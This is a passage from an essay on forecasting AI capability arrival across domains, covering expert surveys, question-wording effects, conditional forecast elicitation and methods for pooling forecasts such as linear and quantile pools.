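Suppose AI's horizon must double six times in each of two domains before the capability arrives. In each domain, there is a 50% chance that the horizon doubles every four months and the capability arrives in two years, and a 50% chance that it doubles every eight months and the capability arrives in four. If the two rates are independent, the chance that both capabilities arrive within two years is 25%, and the arrival date of one doesn't help predict the other. If the two rates are always the same, the chance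 is 50%. In both cases the horizons grow steadily, so their logarithms are perfectly correlated across successive models, and a researcher can't tell from that correlation whether the rates are independent.

This explains part of the correlation in real scores. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Comparing only models from the same month would remove the trend over time, but the result would mostly reflect what each company specialises in.

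It would be more useful to know whether surprises happen in several domains at once. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have been one such surprise. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. METR's time horizon may also have started growing faster at about that time, doubling every four months instead of every seven. Both measures mostly cover software, mathematics and reasoning, so they can't show whether vision or robotics sped up as well. Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

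Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since heavy investment in coding agents didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence.

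Arrival dates in different domains could be linked whether the connection between abilities is deep or contingent. If it is deep, a breakthrough in one domain would bring the others forward. If it is contingent, a breakthrough wouldn't do this, but a fall in investment could still delay every domain at once. A forecaster who believes the connection is contingent should therefore still expect money and computing power to link the dates. But when one domain arrives early for reasons specific to it, that forecaster should revise the dates for other domains less than someone who believes the connection is deep.

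### Crashing waves or a rising tide

Workers need to know whether AI will overtake a few tasks suddenly or improve gradually at most of them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They turned more than 6,000 task descriptions from the US Department of Labor into about 12,000 concrete assignments, and gave each to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager could use the answer as it was.

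In a crashing wave, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in AI moves tasks of a particular length from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In a rising tide, success rates fall only slightly with length, and the same improvement raises them a little for tasks of every length. The researchers found a rising tide, in which making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points from an average of 60%. The slope in METR's data was four times as steep.

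Mertens and colleagues rule out several explanations for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think it more likely comes from the kind of work. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have one right answer, while most office work allows many acceptable ones.

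Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, though success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. The best models gained 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so the 19-point gap amounts to about two years of progress.

If progress is gradual, no single moment marks when a capability arrives, and the forecast date depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster requires. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the log-odds kept rising at that rate, models would reach 80% about a year and a half later and 90% more than two years after that. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 for answers of barely sufficient quality, and call this an upper bound because growth in computing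 power may slow.

This evidence that AI abilities rise together covers only written work. The study first used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. Each assignment had to include all the information needed to complete it, and answers couldn't exceed 700 words. These criteria exclude purely physical work and jobs that take days of dealing with other people, where the gaps in AI ability may be largest.

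### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects AI's abilities to remain uneven, or "jagged", as they are commonly described. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she pointed out that models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions had trouble counting how many times two lines crossed. She gives four reasons to expect such gaps to continue.

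Developers can train a model intensively only where they can easily check its answers. They can do this for mathematics and code, but nobody knows for years whether a business strategy was right. Context is also harder to supply for some jobs than for others. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, whereas a colleague of Toner's who manages university grants relies on knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to phone for an exception. Unlike a scientist's assistant, a customer-service agent or a military system also has to deal with people trying to trick it. Finally, physical work is harder for AI than thinking, and the two are difficult to separate. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that a system without decades of such tinkering could give good advice about the equipment.

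Toner's claim is about the order in which AI abilities arrive and the intervals between them. She doesn't conclude that progress will be slow, and she accepts that AI may eventually do almost everything better than people. METR's results from November 2026 support her point about checking, since models were still weaker where success depends on judgement. Humanity's First Exam supports part of her example. The best models now get nearly all such simple visual questions right on one try, but still don't get them right every time.

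Toner also describes the opposing view, that the unevenness is temporary. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers" that can do any job a person can do from a computer, and others expect automated AI research to fix the remaining weaknesses. A simpler argument, which depends on neither prediction, is that developers can keep adding domains to the training data as long as investors fund it. Epoch AI sees no limit to this in principle. Weak domains would then catch up because companies had paid to train models on them, whether or not the models had any general ability.

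The best recent evidence for this view comes from robotics. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts 44 robot-control systems on one scale, using 395,092 trials from four simulated benchmarks. The odds of success on a given task doubled every 8.5 months on average, and since June 2026 the best system has improved about ten times as fast as before. These doublings are in odds, so they aren't comparable with METR's doublings in task length.

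Some of the progress came from general language models. GPT-5.5, which had no robot training, ranked 39th. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra ranked sixth with the same control software. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, the hardest of the benchmarks, compared with 42% for the best specialised system. In a deep world, we would expect improvement in language models to carry over like this to a domain that Toner had good reason to think would lag. But the trials were in simulation, where nothing breaks and a failed attempt has few consequences.

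The language models were also uneven within robotics. The three that Yang and colleagues analysed scored 12 points higher on open-ended tasks than their overall ability predicted, but 7 points lower on tasks that need precision and 9 points lower on long tasks. Three models on one benchmark are too few to establish a lasting pattern. If the pattern does last, robots that can understand an unfamiliar request will arrive well before robots that can carry it out precisely.

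Whether the unevenness is shrinking can also depend on whether we compare success rates or failure rates. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the predicted success rate ran from 44% on the longest tasks to 67% on the shortest. By 2030 those rates are projected to reach 88% and 97%, which would narrow the gap from 23 percentage points to 9. But AI now fails at the longest tasks 1.7 times as often as at the shortest, and by 2030 it would fail at them four times as often. AI would then be good enough at nearly all of these tasks for an employer who can tolerate one failure in eight, but an employer who can tolerate only one in thirty would still have to wait for the long ones.

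## How should forecasters be asked about many domains?

In 2023, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. A questionnaire about many domains needs careful design, since wording alone may shift forecasts this much even for a single overall milestone.

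### Every task and every occupation

The two dates come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. To keep the survey short, the researchers put many questions to only some of the participants. The question about tasks got 1,714 answers, and the one about occupations got 774.

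| | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable" |
| Special assumption | Science continues without major disruption | None |
| Questions just before it | None about particular occupations | Dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation likely to be among the last |
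| 50% date in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date in the 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |

Under both definitions, participants were to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to estimate when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average reached 50%.

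Machines that can do every task can also do any occupation made up of those tasks, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. But the forecasts in all three surveys put it more than 60 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which the answers of 352 researchers (21% of those invited) already showed this gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. They write that if the questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. They also point to the assumption about science, which only the HLMI question included, and to the list of occupations that came before the other question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people keep a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought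 carefully. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi similarly suggests that people may expect society to bar machines from at least one job. Respondents who pictured either of these futures would have had to overlook the instructions about human advantages and feasibility.

Another possibility is that people read "every task" loosely, as nearly every task, but took "all occupations" literally because they had just named one of the hardest. The last few tasks can make a large difference to the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do given percentages of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. Stating a percentage in the question makes forecasters less likely to imagine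 different milestones.

In a later reanalysis of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts recommended merging the answers to the two questions into one forecast, though it was only moderately confident that this was an improvement. Merging gives a less extreme headline date but hides the evidence that the wording affected the answers.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in its October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were coming soon, but its blog still didn't list them in January 2026.

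### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The same survey randomised the format of its questions. Half the participants saw three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability of arrival by each. The other half saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until each applied. For HLMI, the 50% point was 34 years away in the group with fixed years and 17 years away in the group with fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines roughly 2057 and 2040.

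The difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a change that Grace and colleagues treat as a major shift in opinion. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. This may be because a list running to 50 years leads people to think that 50 years is a normal wait. Researchers could test this by showing some people a list that stops at 20 years.

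Nobody can establish which format is more accurate until more of the milestones arrive. Researchers should therefore use both, assign them at random, and report the results separately. They should not use one format for some domains and the other for the rest, because the difference in format alone could make capabilities in one domain appear to arrive decades after those in another.

### What happens when a question lists the parts

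Dividing AI into domains means naming the parts of something that people usually judge whole, and psychologists have found that naming the parts changes the judgement. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

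s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A₁ and A₂ are separate possibilities that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming the possibilities brings to mind some that people would have overlooked and makes others more vivid.

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the question split natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes raised their total from 32% to 53%. Together, the split estimates added up to 126%.

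Listing domains in a question can push a forecast in either direction, depending on whether they are presented as obstacles or successes. Naming snow, floods and construction zones as reasons driverless cars might still be limited in 2035 should raise the judged chance that they will be. Naming the same conditions as possible successes should raise the judged chance that cars will handle at least one of them by then. Support theory may also explain part of the 69-year gap, since thinking about particular occupations could make it seem more likely that one of them will remain unautomated. An experiment could test this by asking some people about all occupations before mentioning any single one.

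However, unusual examples can lower an estimate, as Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, apparently because the examples directed their attention to rarer causes. Forecasters might therefore give different dates if a questionnaire illustrates "physical work" with watch repair rather than carrying boxes.

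Leaving parts out causes a different error. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". People who saw the whole diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little for the missing branches.

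Adding an "any other domain" line to a questionnaire isn't enough to make up for a missing domain. None of the published forecasts about self-driving cars had a line for snow, and their readers probably didn't add one themselves. A simple precaution is to ask forecasters which domains they consider important before showing them the list, and then to add to the list any that several of them name.

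### Does splitting a judgement make it more accurate?

Splitting a question into parts gives more detail but improves accuracy only in some cases. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), using quantities that people could estimate either directly or by multiplying estimates of the parts. They reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies and found that splitting helped with the nine whose answers were extreme and uncertain, such as very large totals that people have no feel for, but not with the other six. New experiments with 280 people and ten problems had the same result, and for quantities that weren't extreme or uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse.

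Multiplying the estimates of the parts explains both results. Errors partly cancel if people overestimate some parts and underestimate others. But if people already have a fair idea of the total, splitting it replaces one estimate with several, each with its own error, and those errors compound when they go in the same direction.

These experiments used questions with known answers, so they bear only indirectly on arrival dates. The date for AI that can do every job is uncertain, which favours splitting the question. But a forecaster who multiplies separate probabilities as if they were independent can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. It is safer to also ask for the overall date directly and compare it with the date the separate answers imply. If the two dates differ, the forecaster can look for the reason and revise one or the other.

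### Choosing domains and fixing the standard

Forecasters should be asked about domains where the date could change someone's decision. A city deciding whether to build pick-up bays beside a freeway needs a forecast for freeway driving, and a ski resort needs one for driving in snow. If one domain contains another, as freeway driving contains driving on snowy freeways, survey designers should point this out in the questionnaire so that nobody gives the narrower domain an earlier date.

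Each domain needs a standard that a stranger could apply years later. For a self-driving passenger service, for example, the question has to specify who may be in the vehicle, whether remote staff may help, who the passengers are, where the service runs and how long it must last. It also has to specify which records will be used to judge the outcome and who will decide unclear cases.

The questionnaire should specify how long a capability must last to count as having arrived. Waymo's first run of public freeway service, which ended in May 2026, would have met a standard of five consecutive months but not one of twelve. The questionnaire should also specify whether the arrival date is the first or last day of the qualifying period, because with a twelve-month standard the choice moves every date by a year.

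For driverless taxis in the United States, two usable standards might be:

- **Freeways:** one company's taxis carry members of the public on freeways in the same metropolitan area in each of 12 consecutive calendar months.
- **Snow:** one company's taxis carry members of the public while snow is falling, on at least ten days in a single winter when the nearest official weather station records an inch or more of new snow.

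Under both standards, no employee may be in the car. Remote staff may respond when the car requests help but may not steer or brake. The arrival date is the last day needed to meet the standard. A mild winter would delay arrival under the snow standard even if the cars were ready, but without a minimum amount of snow, a light dusting would count.

### Asking for dates and dependence

The next step is to ask for a probability distribution over arrival dates in each domain. Three or four points are enough to draw a curve, provided one is far in the future and the forecaster can say that the capability may never arrive. Showing forecasters the curve lets them correct answers they didn't intend, such as a cumulative probability that falls over time.

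Few surveys ask how forecasts for different tasks depend on each other. In the 2023 survey, each researcher gave dates for four of 39 tasks. If those four were drawn at random, only about 20 people saw any particular pair. Even if everyone had answered for all 39 tasks, the survey would have produced only marginal forecasts, one for each task. Researchers who expect one capability early might also expect another early, but that pattern across people doesn't show how any one of them would revise the second date on learning that the first capability had arrived early.

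The most direct way to find out is to ask a conditional question. The table shows a short questionnaire on the two driving domains, with one imaginary forecaster's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that a service meets the freeway standard by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050? | 45%, 70%, 90%, 97% |
| What is the chance that a service meets the snow standard by the same dates? | 15%, 40%, 75%, 92% |
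| Suppose you learn that a service met the freeway standard by the end of 2030. What is the chance that one also met the snow standard by then? | 50% |
| Suppose you learn that none met the freeway standard by then. What is the chance that one met the snow standard? | 17% |
| Which will arrive first? | Freeways 78%, snow 20%, neither by 2050 2% |
| If both arrive, how many years after freeways will snow arrive? Give values with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being high enough. | −2, 3, 9 |

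The first three answers determine the joint forecast for 2030. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. That leaves 35% for freeways alone, 5% for snow alone and 25% for neither. If the forecaster had treated the two as independent, the chance of both would have been 28%.

The fourth question is a check. The two conditional answers have to average out to the forecaster's overall chance for snow:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × q = 0.4,

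so q must be about 17%. Someone who answers 30% has implied an overall chance of 44%, not 40%, and should reconsider one of the answers. The questions use "suppose you learn" for a reason. News that freeway service has lasted a year is evidence about the software, the companies' budgets and the regulators' mood, all of which matter for snow. "Suppose a court orders California to allow freeway service" would be evidence of much less.

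A question about order is easier to answer, but it reveals little about dependence by itself. Suppose freeways will arrive in either 2028 or 2032 and snow in either 2034 or 2038, with even chances. Freeways certainly come first, yet the two dates could be independent or could move together perfectly. The uncertainty about the gap distinguishes these cases. If the dates move together, the gap is always six years. If they are independent, it could be two, six or ten. In general,

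Var(T₂ − T₁) = Var(T₁) + Var(T₂) − 2 Cov(T₁, T₂),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two dates tend to be early or late together. Suppose the standard deviation of each date is four years. The gap would then have a standard deviation of 5.7 years if the dates were independent and zero if they moved together perfectly. A forecaster who puts it at four years has implied a correlation of 0.5. The formula applies only to futures in which both capabilities arrive.

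With ten domains, asking conditional questions about every pair would add 45 questions for each date. Conditioning on a factor that affects progress in every domain would add far fewer. For example, the questionnaire might ask whether driverless taxis will cover at least five times as many miles on American city streets in 2029 as in 2026, which is a rough measure of investment and technical progress. It would then ask for the chance of arrival in each domain if the taxis reach that mileage and if they don't.

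| | Chance | Freeways by 2030 | Snow by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles grow at least fivefold | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| They don't | 50% | 50% | 20% |

These answers average out to the same 70% and 40% as before. If nothing else links the two domains, the chance of both is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 32%.

The direct conditional question gave 35%, so growth in miles accounts for about four of the seven points by which the forecaster's answer exceeded the figure implied by independence. Something else, such as regulation, must account for the rest, and the forecaster could add it as another driver. For ten domains and one date, this method takes 21 questions, and the answers also give the marginal forecasts. The method assumes that the chosen driver captures all the dependence. Asking direct conditional questions about a few pairs shows whether that is roughly true.

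### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is the most extensive current attempt to ask about AI domain by domain. After three surveys, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute plans to survey the members monthly for at least three years to track how their views change.

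Each LEAP survey has only five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. By comparison, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told participants to expect about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, plus accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting what they believe. Forecasters must also explain their answers in writing.

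Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The main results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, though reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

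The questions cover inputs to AI, such as investment and electricity, as well as capabilities, adoption, effects on society and broad scenarios. Forecasters give either the probability of an event or an estimate of a number, usually with 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. One early question asked for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert predicted 75% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises a later survey, which asked about a benchmark of hard programming problems.

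LEAP also asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving vehicles by the end of 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the share was 0.27% in late 2024, and the median forecast was 20% for experts, 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. Trip data can settle this question clearly, but the share doesn't show which roads the cars will use, since a company could reach 20% without driving on a freeway or in snow.

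Experts from different fields gave similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, hardly more than chance would produce. So, at least on these questions, whether the experts are economists or computer scientists seems to matter less than the wording.

LEAP's problems illustrate how hard it is to word questions well. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because too many people had misunderstood it. They also asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and gave people a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert answered 18%, and nobody knows whether the higher starting figure would have changed that answer.

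### The panel's dates for general AI

Experts in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 gave a median forecast of 2050 for general AI, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also gives the superforecasters' answers, which were close to the experts'.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
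| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens. Without that assumption, the chances are 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the overall chance rises evenly from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the medians of separate answers may not match any one expert's views. But it shows how a conditional question can make a forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

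The same survey asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take people at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is 20 years before their date for general AI, though general AI requires a commercial product that covers nearly all office work, rather than a benchmark result in one field.

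Timing affected this question too. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task length at 80% success was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only people who answered in the last few days could have seen that figure, so each forecast should be recorded with its date.

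### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's scenario questions come closer to a joint forecast than its other questions, because each scenario covers several domains at once. In the "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The "slow" and "moderate" scenarios describe less progress in all these domains. If AI became superb at software but stayed poor at fiction, none of the three scenarios would fit well, and panellists would have to choose the closest.

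LEAP asked experts to predict what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

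Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rapid progress is p. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it if progress were not. The expected share is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Forecasters with different beliefs can give the same answer when asked what share of a panel will say progress was rapid. One who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct would answer 23%, as would one who is sure progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to believe it was. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, forecasters should give the expected share, but if it is the size of the error, they should give the median share, which is zero for the first forecaster.

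The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the objection and corrected both the white paper and the announcement within a month. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't reveal what the experts believed about progress, and some of them may have given their own probability of that scenario by mistake. The panel's other main findings didn't depend on this question.

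The institute asked it this way because no official statistic will record in 2030 whether progress was rapid, and it needed some way to settle the question and award prizes. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scoring people on how well they predict a crowd's forecasts identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on real events, and it doesn't require waiting years for results.

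The question about general AI also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, so the answer is a real probability. It may still lag behind the technology if panellists are slow to agree. For the scenarios, LEAP could ask people for their own probability of each one and, separately, for the share of the panel that will choose it. Readers would want to know the first answer, although only the second could earn a prize.

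## How should forecasts be combined across people and domains?

Many people's forecasts for many domains can be combined across people first or across domains first, and the order can change the answer. It is usually best to average the probabilities that people give to each combination of arrivals, then calculate the chance of a particular milestone. This isn't possible if each person has forecast only some of the domains, in which case whoever combines the forecasts has to assume how arrivals in different domains depend on each other.

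### Three ways to pool forecasts for one domain

Suppose Ana expects driverless taxis to open in a city in 2028 and Ben expects them in 2040. Each is about 95% sure of being right to within two years, so each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. Forecasters have three common ways to pool, or combine, such curves into one.

A linear pool averages probabilities. Let Gⱼ(t) be the probability that person j gives to arrival by date t, and let vⱼ be that person's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are usually equal. The pooled probability is

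G(t) = v₁G₁(t) + … + vₘGₘ(t).

Quantile averaging averages dates instead. It takes the date by which each person thinks arrival is 10% likely and averages those dates, then does the same for every other percentage. If Qⱼ(r) is the date at which person j's probability reaches r, the pooled date is

Q(r) = v₁Q₁(r) + … + vₘQₘ(r).

A logarithmic pool multiplies. If gⱼ(t) is the height of person j's bell curve at date t, the height of the pooled curve is proportional to

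g₁(t)^(v₁) × … × gₘ(t)^(vₘ),

scaled so that the total probability is 100%.

| Method | Pooled forecast for Ana and Ben | Chance of arrival between 2032 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Two humps, at 2028 and 2040 | 0.003% |
| Quantile averaging | One hump, at 2034 | 95% |
| Logarithmic pool | One hump, at 2034 | 95% |

Ana and Ben both think that arrival between 2032 and 2036 is almost impossible, yet two of the methods make it almost certain. That would be sensible if their forecasts differed only because of errors that partly cancel, as when two people measure the same table with poor rulers. But suppose they disagree about how the world works, because Ana thinks today's sensors are good enough and Ben thinks the taxis need a new kind. Arrival will then probably be near 2028 or 2040, and a city that prepared for 2034 would be about six years late or early.

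The linear pool's spread also reflects how much people disagree. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their central dates. For Ana and Ben, that is 1 + 36 = 37, so the pool's standard deviation is about six years. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the central dates are, so Ana and Ben's would be just as narrow if Ben expected 2140.

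Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give different answers when people are not equally confident. If Ben were less confident, with a 95% interval extending six years on either side of his central estimate, the quantile average would still centre on 2034. The logarithmic pool would centre on 2029, because it would give Ana's narrower forecast nine times as much influence as Ben's.

The methods also differ in how they treat people who think a capability may never arrive. Suppose nine people are certain that it will arrive and a tenth gives a 40% chance that it never will. The linear pool puts the chance of "never" at 4%. The quantile average puts it at 40%, because the tenth person has no date for any percentile above the 60th, so the average has none there either. The logarithmic pool puts it at zero, because it multiplies the forecasts together and nine of them are zero. This is a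 strong practical reason to use the linear pool for distant capabilities, which some people think may never arrive.

### Which method is most accurate?

The main argument for averaging quantiles is that linear pools can be too wide. If each person's 90% range contains the truth nine times in ten, the linear pool's 90% range will usually contain it more often. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods give the same mean but the quantile average has lower variance. They compare the methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and argue that the quantile average can be the better forecast even when the linear pool is already too narrow.

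Cooke's evidence favours the linear pool. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields, and tested whether the truth fell inside the pooled ranges about as often as it should. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed this test in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool failed in two. The quantile averages gave narrower ranges, but the truth fell outside them too often. Only 26% of the experts passed the test individually, and averaging overconfident experts' dates produces another overconfident forecast.

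These results suggest that quantile averaging suits forecasters whose ranges are about right, and linear pooling suits overconfident forecasters who disagree. People forecasting AI arrival dates are probably more like Cooke's experts, because they disagree widely and have seen few of their forecasts tested.

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions can be combined by averaging the probabilities or by using a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The average probability is 5.5%, while the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%. Someone who thinks one of the experts is right, but has no idea which, should answer 5.5%. Supporters of the logarithmic pool reply that it has been more accurate in tests on past questions.

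More elaborate methods give some people more weight than others, or correct the pool's width. Cooke's preferred method weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. It had the best combined score for accuracy and narrowness in 40 of the 49 studies, although that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many methods on three datasets, and most beat the simple average and the median. But *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, because those methods fit past data too closely.

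This risk is greater for AI arrival dates because there are few past outcomes to learn from. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, fitted corrections to the width of linear pools using stock returns and daily temperatures in Seattle, both of which produce new outcomes regularly. AI capabilities arrive in each domain only once, so equal weights are hard to improve on until capabilities have arrived in many more domains.

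Equal weighting also guarantees that the squared error of the average date is no larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The difference between the two is the variance of the individual dates. If the taxis open in 2036, Ana is eight years out and Ben four, so their average squared error is 40. Their average date, 2034, has a squared error of 4, and the difference of 36 is the variance of their dates. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results of this kind from single numbers to whole distributions. The pool can still do worse than its best member, because the guarantee only compares it with the members' average.

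### How LEAP pools its answers

LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters described earlier, combines forecasts differently for different purposes. Most of its headline figures are the median of the experts' median forecasts, which a few extreme answers can hardly change. To show the full range of opinion, Murphy and colleagues use a linear pool, fitting a smooth curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and averaging the curves. They weight the answers so that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each count for a quarter of the total, although policy specialists made up about a third of the experts who responded.

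The pooled forecast is wider than a typical expert's. For the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 8% and 35%, and the pool's were 6.9% and 46.2%. Across all questions of this type, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the pool's variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The pool's tails are less reliable than its middle because the experts gave no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the tails depend on the fitted curves.

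For the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, LEAP reports averages instead of medians so that the three figures add up to 100%. Medians can fall far short of that. If three people each gave 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario would be 10%, and the three medians would add up to only 30%.

AI Impacts also used medians when it reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It shaded the area containing the middle half of the researchers' curves to show the disagreement as well as the median.

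### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose an optimist gives freeway driving and snow driving each a 90% chance of arriving by 2035, and a pessimist gives each a 10% chance. Both think the two domains are independent.

| | Both arrive | Only one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Pessimist | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Average their joint forecasts | 41% | 18% | 41% |
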